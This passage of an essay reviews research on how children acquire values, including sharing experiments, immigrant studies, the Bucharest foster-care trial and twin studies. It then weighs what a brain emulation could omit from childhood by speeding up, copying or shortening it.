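A child who refuses one treat so that another child doesn't get four may be acting out of spite or competition. Giving up four treats because the other child has only one looks much more like acting on a value, and this behaviour also varied more between societies. The Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, so the children may have learned a Western norm there, but Blake and colleagues could not test this. The other child was also watching, so some children who refused an advantage may have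 been protecting their reputation. Children in the other four societies may start to refuse an advantage after age 15.

House and colleagues tested whether 255 adults and 833 children aged four to 17, from eight societies, would share when no one was watching. Each person could keep two rewards and give none to an anonymous stranger of about their own age, or keep one and give one. Before choosing, they watched a video in which a local adult said that both choices were fine. Among adults, 54% of the Americans shared, compared with 20% of the Shuar in Ecuador and 20% of the Hadza.

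In seven of the societies, the adults also judged whether sharing or keeping was more correct. Those who judged sharing more correct had about five times the odds of having shared. Even after accounting for a person's own judgement, adults shared more in societies where more people thought sharing was correct. We would expect this if people follow social norms as well as personal ones.

Young children's choices were not clearly related to those of local adults. The relation became positive at about age eight and statistically reliable at about ten. In six of the societies studied, a separate group of children watched a video in which an adult said either that sharing was right and keeping was wrong, or the opposite. Both messages changed what children did. Overall, the message in favour of sharing had a reliable effect from the age of six or seven, but children in Berlin and Phoenix responded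 to both messages by age four.

Children will follow a rule that an adult has just stated several years before they follow local custom unprompted. They may simply be doing what the adult seems to want, as House and colleagues suggest for the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix. The change in middle childhood is probably a greater willingness to give something up to follow a norm that nobody has just mentioned. But the study compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up, and eight societies is a small sample for showing that children's behavior follows that of local adults.

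Experience in middle childhood may also have lasting effects. House and colleagues cite research on civil war in which children who lived through the fighting at ages seven to 12 later shared more equally, while those who were three to six did not. Exposure to the war wasn't random, but the comparison is better than most because families in the same place lived through it with children of different ages.

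Other children may teach fairness just as well as adults do. Jean Piaget argued in 1932 that children learn it mainly from one another, because they have to bargain with their equals but only have to obey adults. In *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, Crittenden and Zes (2015) found that in most pairs of children who shared food, each gave to the other, whether or not they were related, and that older children shared more often and gave more. This is the sort of practice Piaget had in mind. But older children also find more food, so the increase with age doesn't necessarily mean that practice made them more generous.

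### Moving to a new society

Children who grow up in one place get older and gain experience of its customs at the same rate. Researchers can separate the two by studying immigrants, because some arrive as babies and others as adults. Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011), in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, surveyed 232 people aged 18 to 60 who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. They had arrived between the ages of one and 50 and lived in Canada for two to 39 years. A questionnaire measured how strongly they identified with Canadian culture, including whether they enjoyed typical North American jokes.

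People who had arrived in Canada before about age 14.5 identified with it more the longer they had been there, but extra years made no reliable difference for those who had arrived later. Neither age at arrival nor time in Canada affected how strongly people identified with Chinese culture.

The statistical model assumed that the effect of each extra year in Canada declines steadily with age at arrival. The figure of 14.5 is roughly the age at which that effect became too small to distinguish from zero, not the age at which a sensitive window closes. With more participants, the cut-off would probably have come later. *US Immigrants' Patterns of Acculturation* (2015) repeated the test with 569 immigrants to the United States, recruited online. Those who arrived younger and those who had stayed longer were again more acculturated, but there was no sign of a sensitive window.

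Identifying with a country is also different from sharing its values. Kunievsky's *The Effect of Age at Arrival* (2026) is a better study for this purpose. It compares siblings who came to Britain at different ages, using a sample of 729 people from 305 families. Siblings who moved together have the same parents and have lived in Britain for the same number of years, but they were different ages when they arrived.

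Immigrants who arrived in Britain at an older age agreed more that a husband should earn the money and a wife look after the home. On a five-point scale, each extra year of age at arrival moved the average answer 0.041 points towards agreement. The average age at arrival was five, so arriving after birth accounts for about 0.2 points of the 0.365-point gap between immigrants and people born in Britain. Using the full range of answers, Kunievsky calculates that at least 14.8% of the immigrants would have to change their answer for the two groups to match. If all of them had arrived at birth, that minimum would be 6.3%. Age at arrival made essentially no difference for people from Western Europe, the United States and Canada, presumably because their parents' countries had norms similar to Britain's.

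The sibling who arrived older is also older when answering the survey, and Kunievsky can separate the effect of age at arrival from that of age at the survey only because some siblings moved or answered in different years. After adjusting for age at the survey, the result for husbands and wives held, but a similar result about whether small children suffer when their mothers work did not. The model also assumes that every year of delay has the same effect, so it could not have detected a cut-off age even if one exists.

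In *The childbearing of immigrants who arrived as children*, Ben Wilson compared the number and timing of births among immigrants who had come to Sweden as children. Those who arrived as infants were more likely to adapt to Swedish patterns than those who arrived as teenagers, according to Stockholm University's *Young immigrants adapt to Swedish childbearing norms* (2025). The study found little evidence of a critical age for adapting to Swedish childbearing patterns, and its main results held when it compared members of the same family.

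A gradual decline of this kind has two possible explanations. An older child's brain may be less ready to take up new norms, or the child may be just as ready but have already spent 12 years learning different ones. Telling these apart would require studying children who had learned little from anyone before they arrived.

### Children who grew up without a caregiver

Some children in Romanian institutions came close to that condition. They had food and shelter, but the staff worked in shifts and cared for too many children to form a relationship with each. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only large randomised trial of family care for such children. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* describes how researchers recruited 136 children under 31 months old and assigned 68 at random to foster families, whom the project trained and supported.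 The other 68 received the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. The average child was 22 months old at the start. The researchers did not stop anyone from leaving an institution later, and many children in the usual-care group eventually joined families. The trial therefore compares getting a good family early with getting one later or not at all, which probably makes the benefits of family care look smaller than they are.

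Different teams have since tested the children's attachment, their concern for others, what they expect from close relationships, and their intelligence:

| Outcome | Age | Foster care compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Secure attachment to a caregiver | 3½ | 49% against 18% |
| Callous and unemotional traits | 12 | Similar average scores, but fewer very high ones |
| Expecting support from others (scale of 1 to 7) | 16 | 3.79 against 3.60, not statistically significant |
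| IQ | 18 | 9 points higher |

In the attachment study, Anna Smyke and colleagues (2010) found that 65% of children who had never lived in an institution were securely attached. Children who joined a foster family before the age of two did better than those who joined later. Humphreys, King and colleagues report in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (2022) that the IQ gain lasted for 16 years but did not bring the foster children up to the level of others in Bucharest. Foster care also did little for symptoms of attention deficit disorder. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* pools nearly 20 years of assessments. According to Padilla's account of it, *Foster care improves well-being, IQ of children under institutional care* (2023), the overall benefit stayed stable as the children grew up.

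The trial's closest measure of values is its test for callous and unemotional traits, such as indifference to other people's feelings. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that children in the usual-care group were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off at age 12. Since the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, this result depends on a small number of children with high scores. Among boys, the benefit seemed to come through how well the caregiver had responded to the child's distress at three and a half, and not through the caregiver's warmth. This finding about boys needs confirmation in a larger sample.

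Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality Across Development*, asked 121 of the participants, at age 16, to make up stories from prompts, such as one about a maths test that had gone badly. The researchers scored how far the people in each story asked for help and got it. Participants who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15, compared with 3.69 for those who had. Good care at ages eight and 12 was a stronger predictor of higher scores than good care before five.

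The researchers measured care differently at different ages, which may be partly why later care appears to matter more. At 30 and 42 months they rated an hour and a half of video. From 54 months on they relied on staff who had known the families for years and probably judged them more accurately. The results still suggest that a teenager's expectations of other people are not fixed by age three.

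Romanian children whom British families adopted in the 1990s provide a second source of evidence. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (2019) describes a study of 165 of them who had spent between a few months and three and a half years in institutions. Those who left within six months were largely unaffected, according to *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, while problems were much more common among those who stayed longer. In *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, a 2026 follow-up into adulthood, these problems included autistic traits and being too friendly with strangers. People who had received therapy or special schooling as children tended to improve. The children were not randomly assigned to leave early or late, but few people think existing differences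 between them explain so sharp a change at six months.

Both studies show that young children need someone who responds to them. They are weaker evidence about values, because an institution deprives a child of conversation, play and affection all at once. The adoptees' early problems lasted even though most of their childhood was still ahead, so extra years in a good family don't automatically make up for a bad start.

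### The case for a smaller role

Childhood might matter less for values if children are born with some of them. *The emergence of human prosociality* (2014) reports that by 14 months, children help adults by handing them things that are out of reach. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* reviews experiments in which 15-month-old babies look longer when someone divides things unequally, which suggests they expect equal division.

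Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the most famous result of this kind in 2007. They showed babies a puppet-like character struggling up a hill, with one character who pushed it up and another who pushed it down. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds then reached for the helper. Many later studies found a weaker preference. In 2024 Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories ran the same version of the experiment with more than a thousand babies between five and ten months old. Of those who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49% chose the helper, close to the rate expected from random choice.

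The laboratories showed an animated film instead of a live performance, and babies may follow films less well. But the original result suggested a preference strong enough that it should have survived the change. The evidence that babies prefer helpers is now weak. Early generosity is not universal either. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (2023) cites a study of three- and five-year-olds in seven cultures who could share food with an experimenter. In four of the cultures, the most common choice was to keep all of it.

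Twin studies are a stronger reason to doubt that upbringing determines values. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so a simple estimate of how much of the variation goes with genes is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) compared American twins' answers to 28 political questions, many of them about moral issues such as abortion and the death penalty. Genes accounted for about 43% of the variation in the overall score, and growing up in the same family for about 22%. Reviews of twin studies of broader values, such as kindness or ambition, also find that genes explain a substantial share of the variation, and usually that growing up in the same family has little effect.

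In 2009 Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported that identical twins aged nine to 17 were no more alike in their political attitudes than fraternal twins, so the similarity within pairs seemed to come from the family. Genetic influence appeared only at about 20, when many of the twins had left home. Parents may therefore strongly influence their children's attitudes at first, but less once the children can choose their own company.

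But heritability describes only differences between people in a given population. Nearly all of these twins grew up in the same country, with caregivers, schools and friends, and comparing them can't reveal the effect of anything they all had. If every child in a society learns that slavery is wrong, that belief will not appear in the estimates. Genes may influence which values a person adopts from among those that childhood supplies.

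Values also change after childhood. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin found in 1989 that Americans' political attitudes were most changeable between 18 and 25, and much steadier after that. But many older adults must have changed their minds about same-sex marriage, because American support in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, far too fast for young people replacing old ones to explain it all. This issue may be an exception. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) followed the same American adults over several years and found that on most questions people moved back and forth around a settled opinion. Lasting change was mostly limited to a few prominent issues such as gay rights.

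### Caregivers, dependence or years

The evidence is strongest for the role of caregivers. The two groups of children in the Bucharest trial were equally helpless, had equally plastic brains and grew up for the same number of years. Only one group had families early on, and this difference alone changed the children's attachments and intelligence, and perhaps their concern for others. Helplessness evidently does not have the effects that Kliesch describes unless someone responds to it. But the trial can't show that caregivers pass on particular values, and children seem to learn their society's norms from many people.

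Plasticity and the amount of experience are much harder to separate. A child who arrives in a country at age 12 has an older brain and ten more years of other customs to unlearn than one who arrives at age 2. No experiment has tested whether practice with other children is necessary, since almost every child gets some.

The ages at which people acquire values don't match the length of childhood very well either. Children start to follow local adults in sharing at eight to ten, which would leave another eight years of growing up unexplained. Political attitudes stay changeable until about 25, long after the body has stopped growing. If acquiring values were the reason for a long childhood, we would expect the two to end at about the same time.

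No study has varied the length of childhood alone. The closest natural case is very early puberty, which speeds up physical and hormonal changes but leaves most of the brain's development on its usual schedule and doesn't change how many years the child has spent among other people. An eight-year-old who begins to share as the local adults do has had eight years of experience and eight years of brain growth. Researchers don't know whether the same experience in half the time would have the same result.

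## What a brain emulation could leave out

Nobody can give a child the same upbringing in half the time, because neither the child's brain development nor the people around the child can be sped up to match. The makers of a brain emulation could run the brain faster than the people it talks to, change how quickly its neurons mature, or skip childhood by copying an adult. What they would lose depends on what childhood is for.

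### How far brain emulation has got

These choices are still hypothetical. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count a model as an emulation only if it produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre. Researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons controlling a simulated body. The simulated fly walks and grooms itself but can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). A newer map of a male fly, which includes the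 insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, inspired many online demonstrations in September. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that most of them don't run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that nobody has uploaded a fly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) considers emulations of insects and small fish possible within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human one is a few decades away.

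We would learn little about emulating childhood from successfully emulating a fly. Mineault explains that one fly's brain is wired much like another's and that this wiring largely determines what the brain does, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does comes from learning. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models of plasticity on a scale from a completely static network to one whose connections grow and get pruned, and they rate learning on a scale from none to learning over years. Emulating a childhood would require a model at the top of both scales.

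### Why have we not evolved a shorter childhood?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a test for any attempt to improve on human biology, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Changed tradeoffs:** conditions are different now. Storing fat was useful when food often ran out.
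- **Value discordance:** the change would leave people with fewer descendants, but they want it anyway, as with contraception.
- **Evolutionary restrictions:** natural selection had no way to produce the change. It could hardly have given us titanium bones.

If no answer fits, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, keep the three answers but rename two of them "altered tradeoffs" and "evolutionary incapacity". They also compare the test to G. K. Chesterton's rule that you shouldn't take down a fence until you know why someone put it up.

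Both versions use the birth canal as an example of a changed tradeoff, since caesareans have partly removed the limit on the size of a baby's head. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest more brain growth in the womb, or a slightly longer period of brain growth in infancy, rather than a faster childhood. They argue that slower maturation would always have helped to keep the newborn's head small and reduce its energy needs, but that it was "vastly riskier" for our ancestors than it is now. The argument assumes the pelvic and energy limits, which the evidence does not firmly support, but the point about risk would hold without them.

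The same question applies to a proposal to shorten childhood. Our ancestors risked dying before they had children, and every year's delay used up some of a woman's fertile years. Selection pressure to shorten childhood was therefore already strong, yet childhood stayed long. An emulated child needs no food, can't catch measles and can have a backup. This reduces the disadvantages of a long childhood, so the changed tradeoff favours keeping it long or even lengthening it. The child's small body is an exception because it saves food, which a simulated body doesn't need. An emulated child could therefore have a bigger body whenever that was useful.

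Evolutionary restrictions, or limits on what evolution could produce, poorly explain why the neuronal clocks in humans make neurons mature slowly. Chimpanzee neurons mature faster, so evolution could probably have produced a somewhat faster clock in humans. Bostrom and colleagues warn against using this explanation where selection could have produced the same result another way. It does work for things that only a computer can do, such as running an entire brain a thousand times faster or copying an adult's mind.

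Value discordance could justify a change in either direction. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Selection might have opposed such a change because compassionate people spared their enemies, but we might want it for that reason. If some part of childhood makes people care about strangers, selection may have provided less of it than we would choose. Makers who mainly wanted productive workers might prefer to cut that part, but they would need to know what else they were cutting. Bostrom and colleagues mention that mice engineered to have better memories also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

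When several explanations of a trait are plausible, Bostrom and colleagues advise applying the test to each in turn. If childhood is long because small bodies save food, an emulation could do without the small body. If it is long because experience has to shape unfinished circuits, ending it early would do damage. When the results conflict like this, they recommend weighing the odds or finding out more first. A backup would let the makers start again, but it wouldn't undo what the emulated child had already lived through.

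Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking evolution's chains*, object that the test assumes evolution produces better designs than it does. They also argue that a trait's history is a poor guide to the effects of changing it, and that we should look at cause and effect during development instead. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution only makes their test too cautious, so a proposal that passes is even more likely to be good.

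This answers the first objection but not the second. The test can also be too lenient, because Bostrom and colleagues drop their warning about an improvement once they have found one sufficient reason why we would not have evolved it. Someone convinced that babies are helpless because of the birth canal would have such a reason, and might remove something that children now need. Still, the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because in a later version of their essay Powell and Buchanan find some truth in appeals to the wisdom of nature and call for cautionary rules of their own.

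### Why the origin of childhood doesn't settle what can go

Bostrom and colleagues avoid this mistake themselves when they discuss sleep. Sleep saves energy, but it also has other functions that scientists don't fully understand. Having plenty of food, as most people now do, doesn't replace those functions, so it doesn't show that we could sleep less.

Even if infant helplessness began with a tight birth canal, it may now help babies learn. Caregivers hand a baby what it can't reach, and Kliesch hypothesizes that this is how the baby learns to watch and use other people. The makers of an emulated baby could give it a simulated hand that fetched whatever it looked at. That would remove the helplessness, but the baby might then take less interest in the people around it.

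Removing part of a trait can also be worse than removing all of it. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the human appendix may have survived because a smaller appendix gets infected more easily. Evolution would have had to pass through that worse stage to get rid of the appendix, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once. Similarly, an emulation whose plasticity ended at ten might be worse off than one with a full childhood or one copied from an adult, because it would have to live as an adult with a ten-year-old's judgement.

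The opposite mistake is to assume that because childhood is useful, all eighteen years of it are necessary. If a child needs a certain amount of some experience, then

time needed = amount needed / amount gained per year

and when several processes run side by side, the slowest determines how long childhood has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain takes 12 years to mature and that learning to live with other people takes 18, because only so many quarrels and friendships come up in a year. Speeding up the brain alone would change nothing. If the child could get the same social experience twice as fast, that part would take nine years, and childhood would last 12 because the brain would now be the slowest process.

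Nobody knows how much of childhood a brain emulation could leave out. Children don't need 18 years to hear enough speech to learn a language, but some visual skills can't develop until tissue matures. People also generally remember more from practice spread over several days than from the same practice in one sitting. So even where learning depends on the amount of experience, there may be a limit to how much that experience can be compressed.

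### Starting from an adult, a child or a newborn

What an emulation could leave out depends on the brain it starts from.

| | Scanned adult | Scanned six-year-old | Brain grown from a newborn state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Hunger, disease | Hunger, disease, food for a growing body | The same, and any need for a birth canal or a mother's energy supply |
| Copied unless edited | Adult wiring, memories, values, remaining plasticity | Unfinished wiring and the neuronal clocks | Newborn wiring, innate drives and the neuronal clocks |
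| Still needed | Company and new experience | About 12 more years of experience, with caregivers and friends | All the experience of a childhood, with caregivers and friends |

An adult whose brain is emulated has already had a childhood, and a good copy keeps its effects on the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

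The makers of an emulation might freeze its synapses after scanning an adult, so that the adult's values could not drift. Henry Molaison, the best-known human case of amnesia, offers a partial comparison. After surgeons removed most of his hippocampus in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of events, but his personality seemed to change little. Existing values can therefore probably survive without new memories. But Molaison could still learn some skills, while a completely frozen emulation couldn't learn anything. It might go on loving someone who had died and never be able to remember the death, and its values would fit the world less well every year.

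Nobody knows how far a person's values would drift in an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed, which would live through a thousand years in one. Most adults' opinions only move back and forth around a settled position, which might also make freezing seem unnecessary, but the evidence for this covers only a few years of ordinary life. Going back to a saved copy now and then would limit the drift, but it would also erase any good reasons the person had found for changing their mind.

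Raising an adult's plasticity has the opposite danger: an adult made as changeable as a child could lose old values while learning new ones. Dissolving the protein mesh restored plasticity in the visual cortex of adult rats, and an emulation's makers could try for the same effect across the whole brain, perhaps to help an old mind learn new customs. But a loss of plasticity may protect things learned early, as the language models that forgot their first language suggest.

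The makers could also change someone's values by accident. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, signalling peptides and the brain's non-neuronal cells among the things a faithful emulation may or may not need. A person who never again feels hungry or tired may start to care about different things, even if the copy of the wiring is perfect.

A scanned six-year-old still has most of childhood to come. At that age, most children don't yet share the way local adults do. The scan may not capture what the child needs to grow up. Electron microscopes show the connections between neurons but very little about the molecules inside them, and the neuronal clocks consist of molecules, such as the marks that keep mature genes silent. A model built from the wiring alone would lack these clocks and would not develop past age six unless its makers added rules for growth and pruning.

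If the scan did include the clocks that time brain development, the makers could run them faster than the child gained experience. The brain would then prune its connections before experience had shown which ones were useful, and stabilise what was left. It would look adult early but would have learned less. The hormones of puberty come mostly from the rest of the body, so without a simulated body or a substitute for it, a child's brain might never get the signals that begin adolescence.

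Starting with a newborn brain takes the most work. Someone who scanned a baby after birth would gain nothing from having no birth canal, because the brain would already have grown under any limits the womb imposes. To escape those limits, the makers would have to grow the brain in simulation from an earlier stage. Peter McCluskey (2016), in *Will young ems be created?*, guesses that emulating an embryo would be two to five times as hard as emulating an adult brain, because the model needs more types of cell. The model would also have to be more accurate, since small errors in cell division build up. It takes 36 doublings to turn one cell into 69 billion, so a model that made 1% too many cells at each doubling would end up with 43% too many.

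Even a perfect emulation of a newborn brain would need a whole childhood, with light and sound in a workable order, a body to practise with, people who respond to it and, later, other children. Its makers could choose when each kind of experience began, but the quails that saw light inside the egg are a reason not to start everything as early as possible.

### Eighteen years in a week

The simplest way to shorten childhood is to run the whole simulation faster. At 1,000 times normal speed, 18 years in the simulation pass in 6.6 days for people outside it. The neuronal clocks speed up with everything else, so the brain develops in its usual order and the child still lives through 18 years.

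But if the caregiver is one of those people, the child gets a thousandth of the usual contact for every hour it lives. A caregiver who never slept or left the room would provide 158 hours of attention in the whole childhood, or 86 seconds for each of the child's days. The caregiver would also seem a thousand times slower than normal to the child. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute would say one word every 400 seconds of the child's time. If the child smiled and the caregiver smiled back half a second later, the child would wait more than eight minutes for the response.

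Extra caregivers wouldn't solve this, because each would be just as slow. The makers could play recordings at high speed, and the child might learn a good deal of language from them. But a recording can't respond to the child, and evidence from Romanian institutions suggests that children need someone who responds to them.

One solution is to slow the child down whenever it is with other people and speed it up when it is asleep or alone. If the child spends a fraction f of its time with people who live at normal speed, then

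calendar time = 18 years × (f + (1 − f) / 1,000)

| The child's time with normal-speed people | Calendar time for 18 years |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 days |
| 4 hours a day | 3 years |
| 8 hours a day | 6 years |
| 14 hours a day | 10.5 years |

The time spent with people accounts for nearly all the calendar time, so above a certain point a faster computer makes almost no difference.

The other solution is for the caregivers to be emulations running at the same speed as the child. The child would then get a normal amount of contact per hour, and the whole upbringing would take a week of outside time. But each caregiver would have spent eighteen years of their own life on it. The makers might be tempted to save effort by restarting the same saved copy of a parent every morning. That parent would never remember the day before, so the child would grow up with someone who didn't know how it had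 changed since the copy was made. Even the staff of the Romanian institutions got to know the children a little. Friends would also have to run at the child's speed, and each would need an upbringing too.

### Skipping childhood, shortening it or drawing it out

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a competitive economy in which most workers are emulations ("ems") running at roughly 1,000 times human speed. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson writes that this economy would need scans of a small number of humans, "especially children", because he expects minds to become less flexible with experience even when the brain doesn't age. He doesn't assume in the book that anyone can grow an emulated brain from conception, which he considers a substantial further step.

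In Hanson's view, a few minds would have a full childhood and the rest would be copies of them. If the makers copied one successful adult a million times, each copy's share of the original eighteen years would be less than ten minutes, so shortening childhood would gain little. The disadvantage is that a whole population would have the values of a handful of people, most of whom grew up in a very different world.

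McCluskey thinks emulations made from children would adapt to the new world better than those made from adults. The studies of immigrants give this some support, though each year of age made only a small difference. He also doubts that children would be easy to obtain, because most countries would treat destructively scanning a healthy person as murder. Hanson replies that if scanning children were very profitable, the few places that allowed it would soon outcompete the others.

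In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that people are born with a few simple preferences and a disposition to acquire others from what happens to them, so most of the information in an adult's values comes from experience rather than genes. He asks whether the builders of an artificial intelligence could imitate this process, and remarks that with good enough emulations it would be easier to start from an adult brain, which already has human values. The emulation's values would still depend on a childhood, but it could be the one the scanned person had already had. The same argument implies that if an emulation started as an infant, changing the events of its childhood would change its resulting values, but it doesn't imply that the childhood must last any minimum number of years.

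Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts more weight on innate drives. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a large part that learns during life, including the cortex, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains these drives. They determine what feels rewarding and so steer what the rest of the brain learns to want. Byrnes thinks the social drives among them are why most people come to care about others. Someone with unusual social drives can grow up in a loving family and still turn out callous.

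If Byrnes is right, emulating only an infant's cortex could produce a quick learner that cared about nobody, however long and kind its upbringing. With the drives intact, a shorter childhood might do little harm, as long as it still included the experiences that the drives respond to. Byrnes also expects the drives to go on shaping people as adults. That expectation fits the twin studies of political attitudes better than it fits the lasting problems of the Romanian adoptees. As Byrnes acknowledges, nobody has worked out how the social drives operate in the brain. An emulation could copy them without anyone understanding them, but the makers might have to raise the child to find out whether the copy worked.

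In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes that we assume an emulation has the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, which would give an emulated child the same claims as any other child. He also argues that emulated people could not really enjoy human rights without access to real-time interaction, because someone running at a very different speed is cut off from everyone else. By that standard, it would be wrong to run a child at 1,000 times the speed of its only caregivers.

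Under Sandberg's principle, it would also be hard to justify the experiment that would settle how long childhood has to be. Researchers could start two copies of the same emulated newborn, give one an 18-year childhood and the other a nine-year childhood, and compare the adults. No study of real children could be so well controlled. But if the shorter childhood harmed the second copy, a person would have to live with the result, and a newborn can't consent to that risk as an adult volunteer can.

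An emulated child who stays highly plastic for fifty years also stays dependent all that time on whoever runs the computer, and its values stay open to whatever they choose to teach it. These risks remain even though an emulated child needs no food and has no fertile years to lose. A longer childhood would also supply the flexible minds in demand in Hanson's economy, which is a reason someone might choose it despite the risks.
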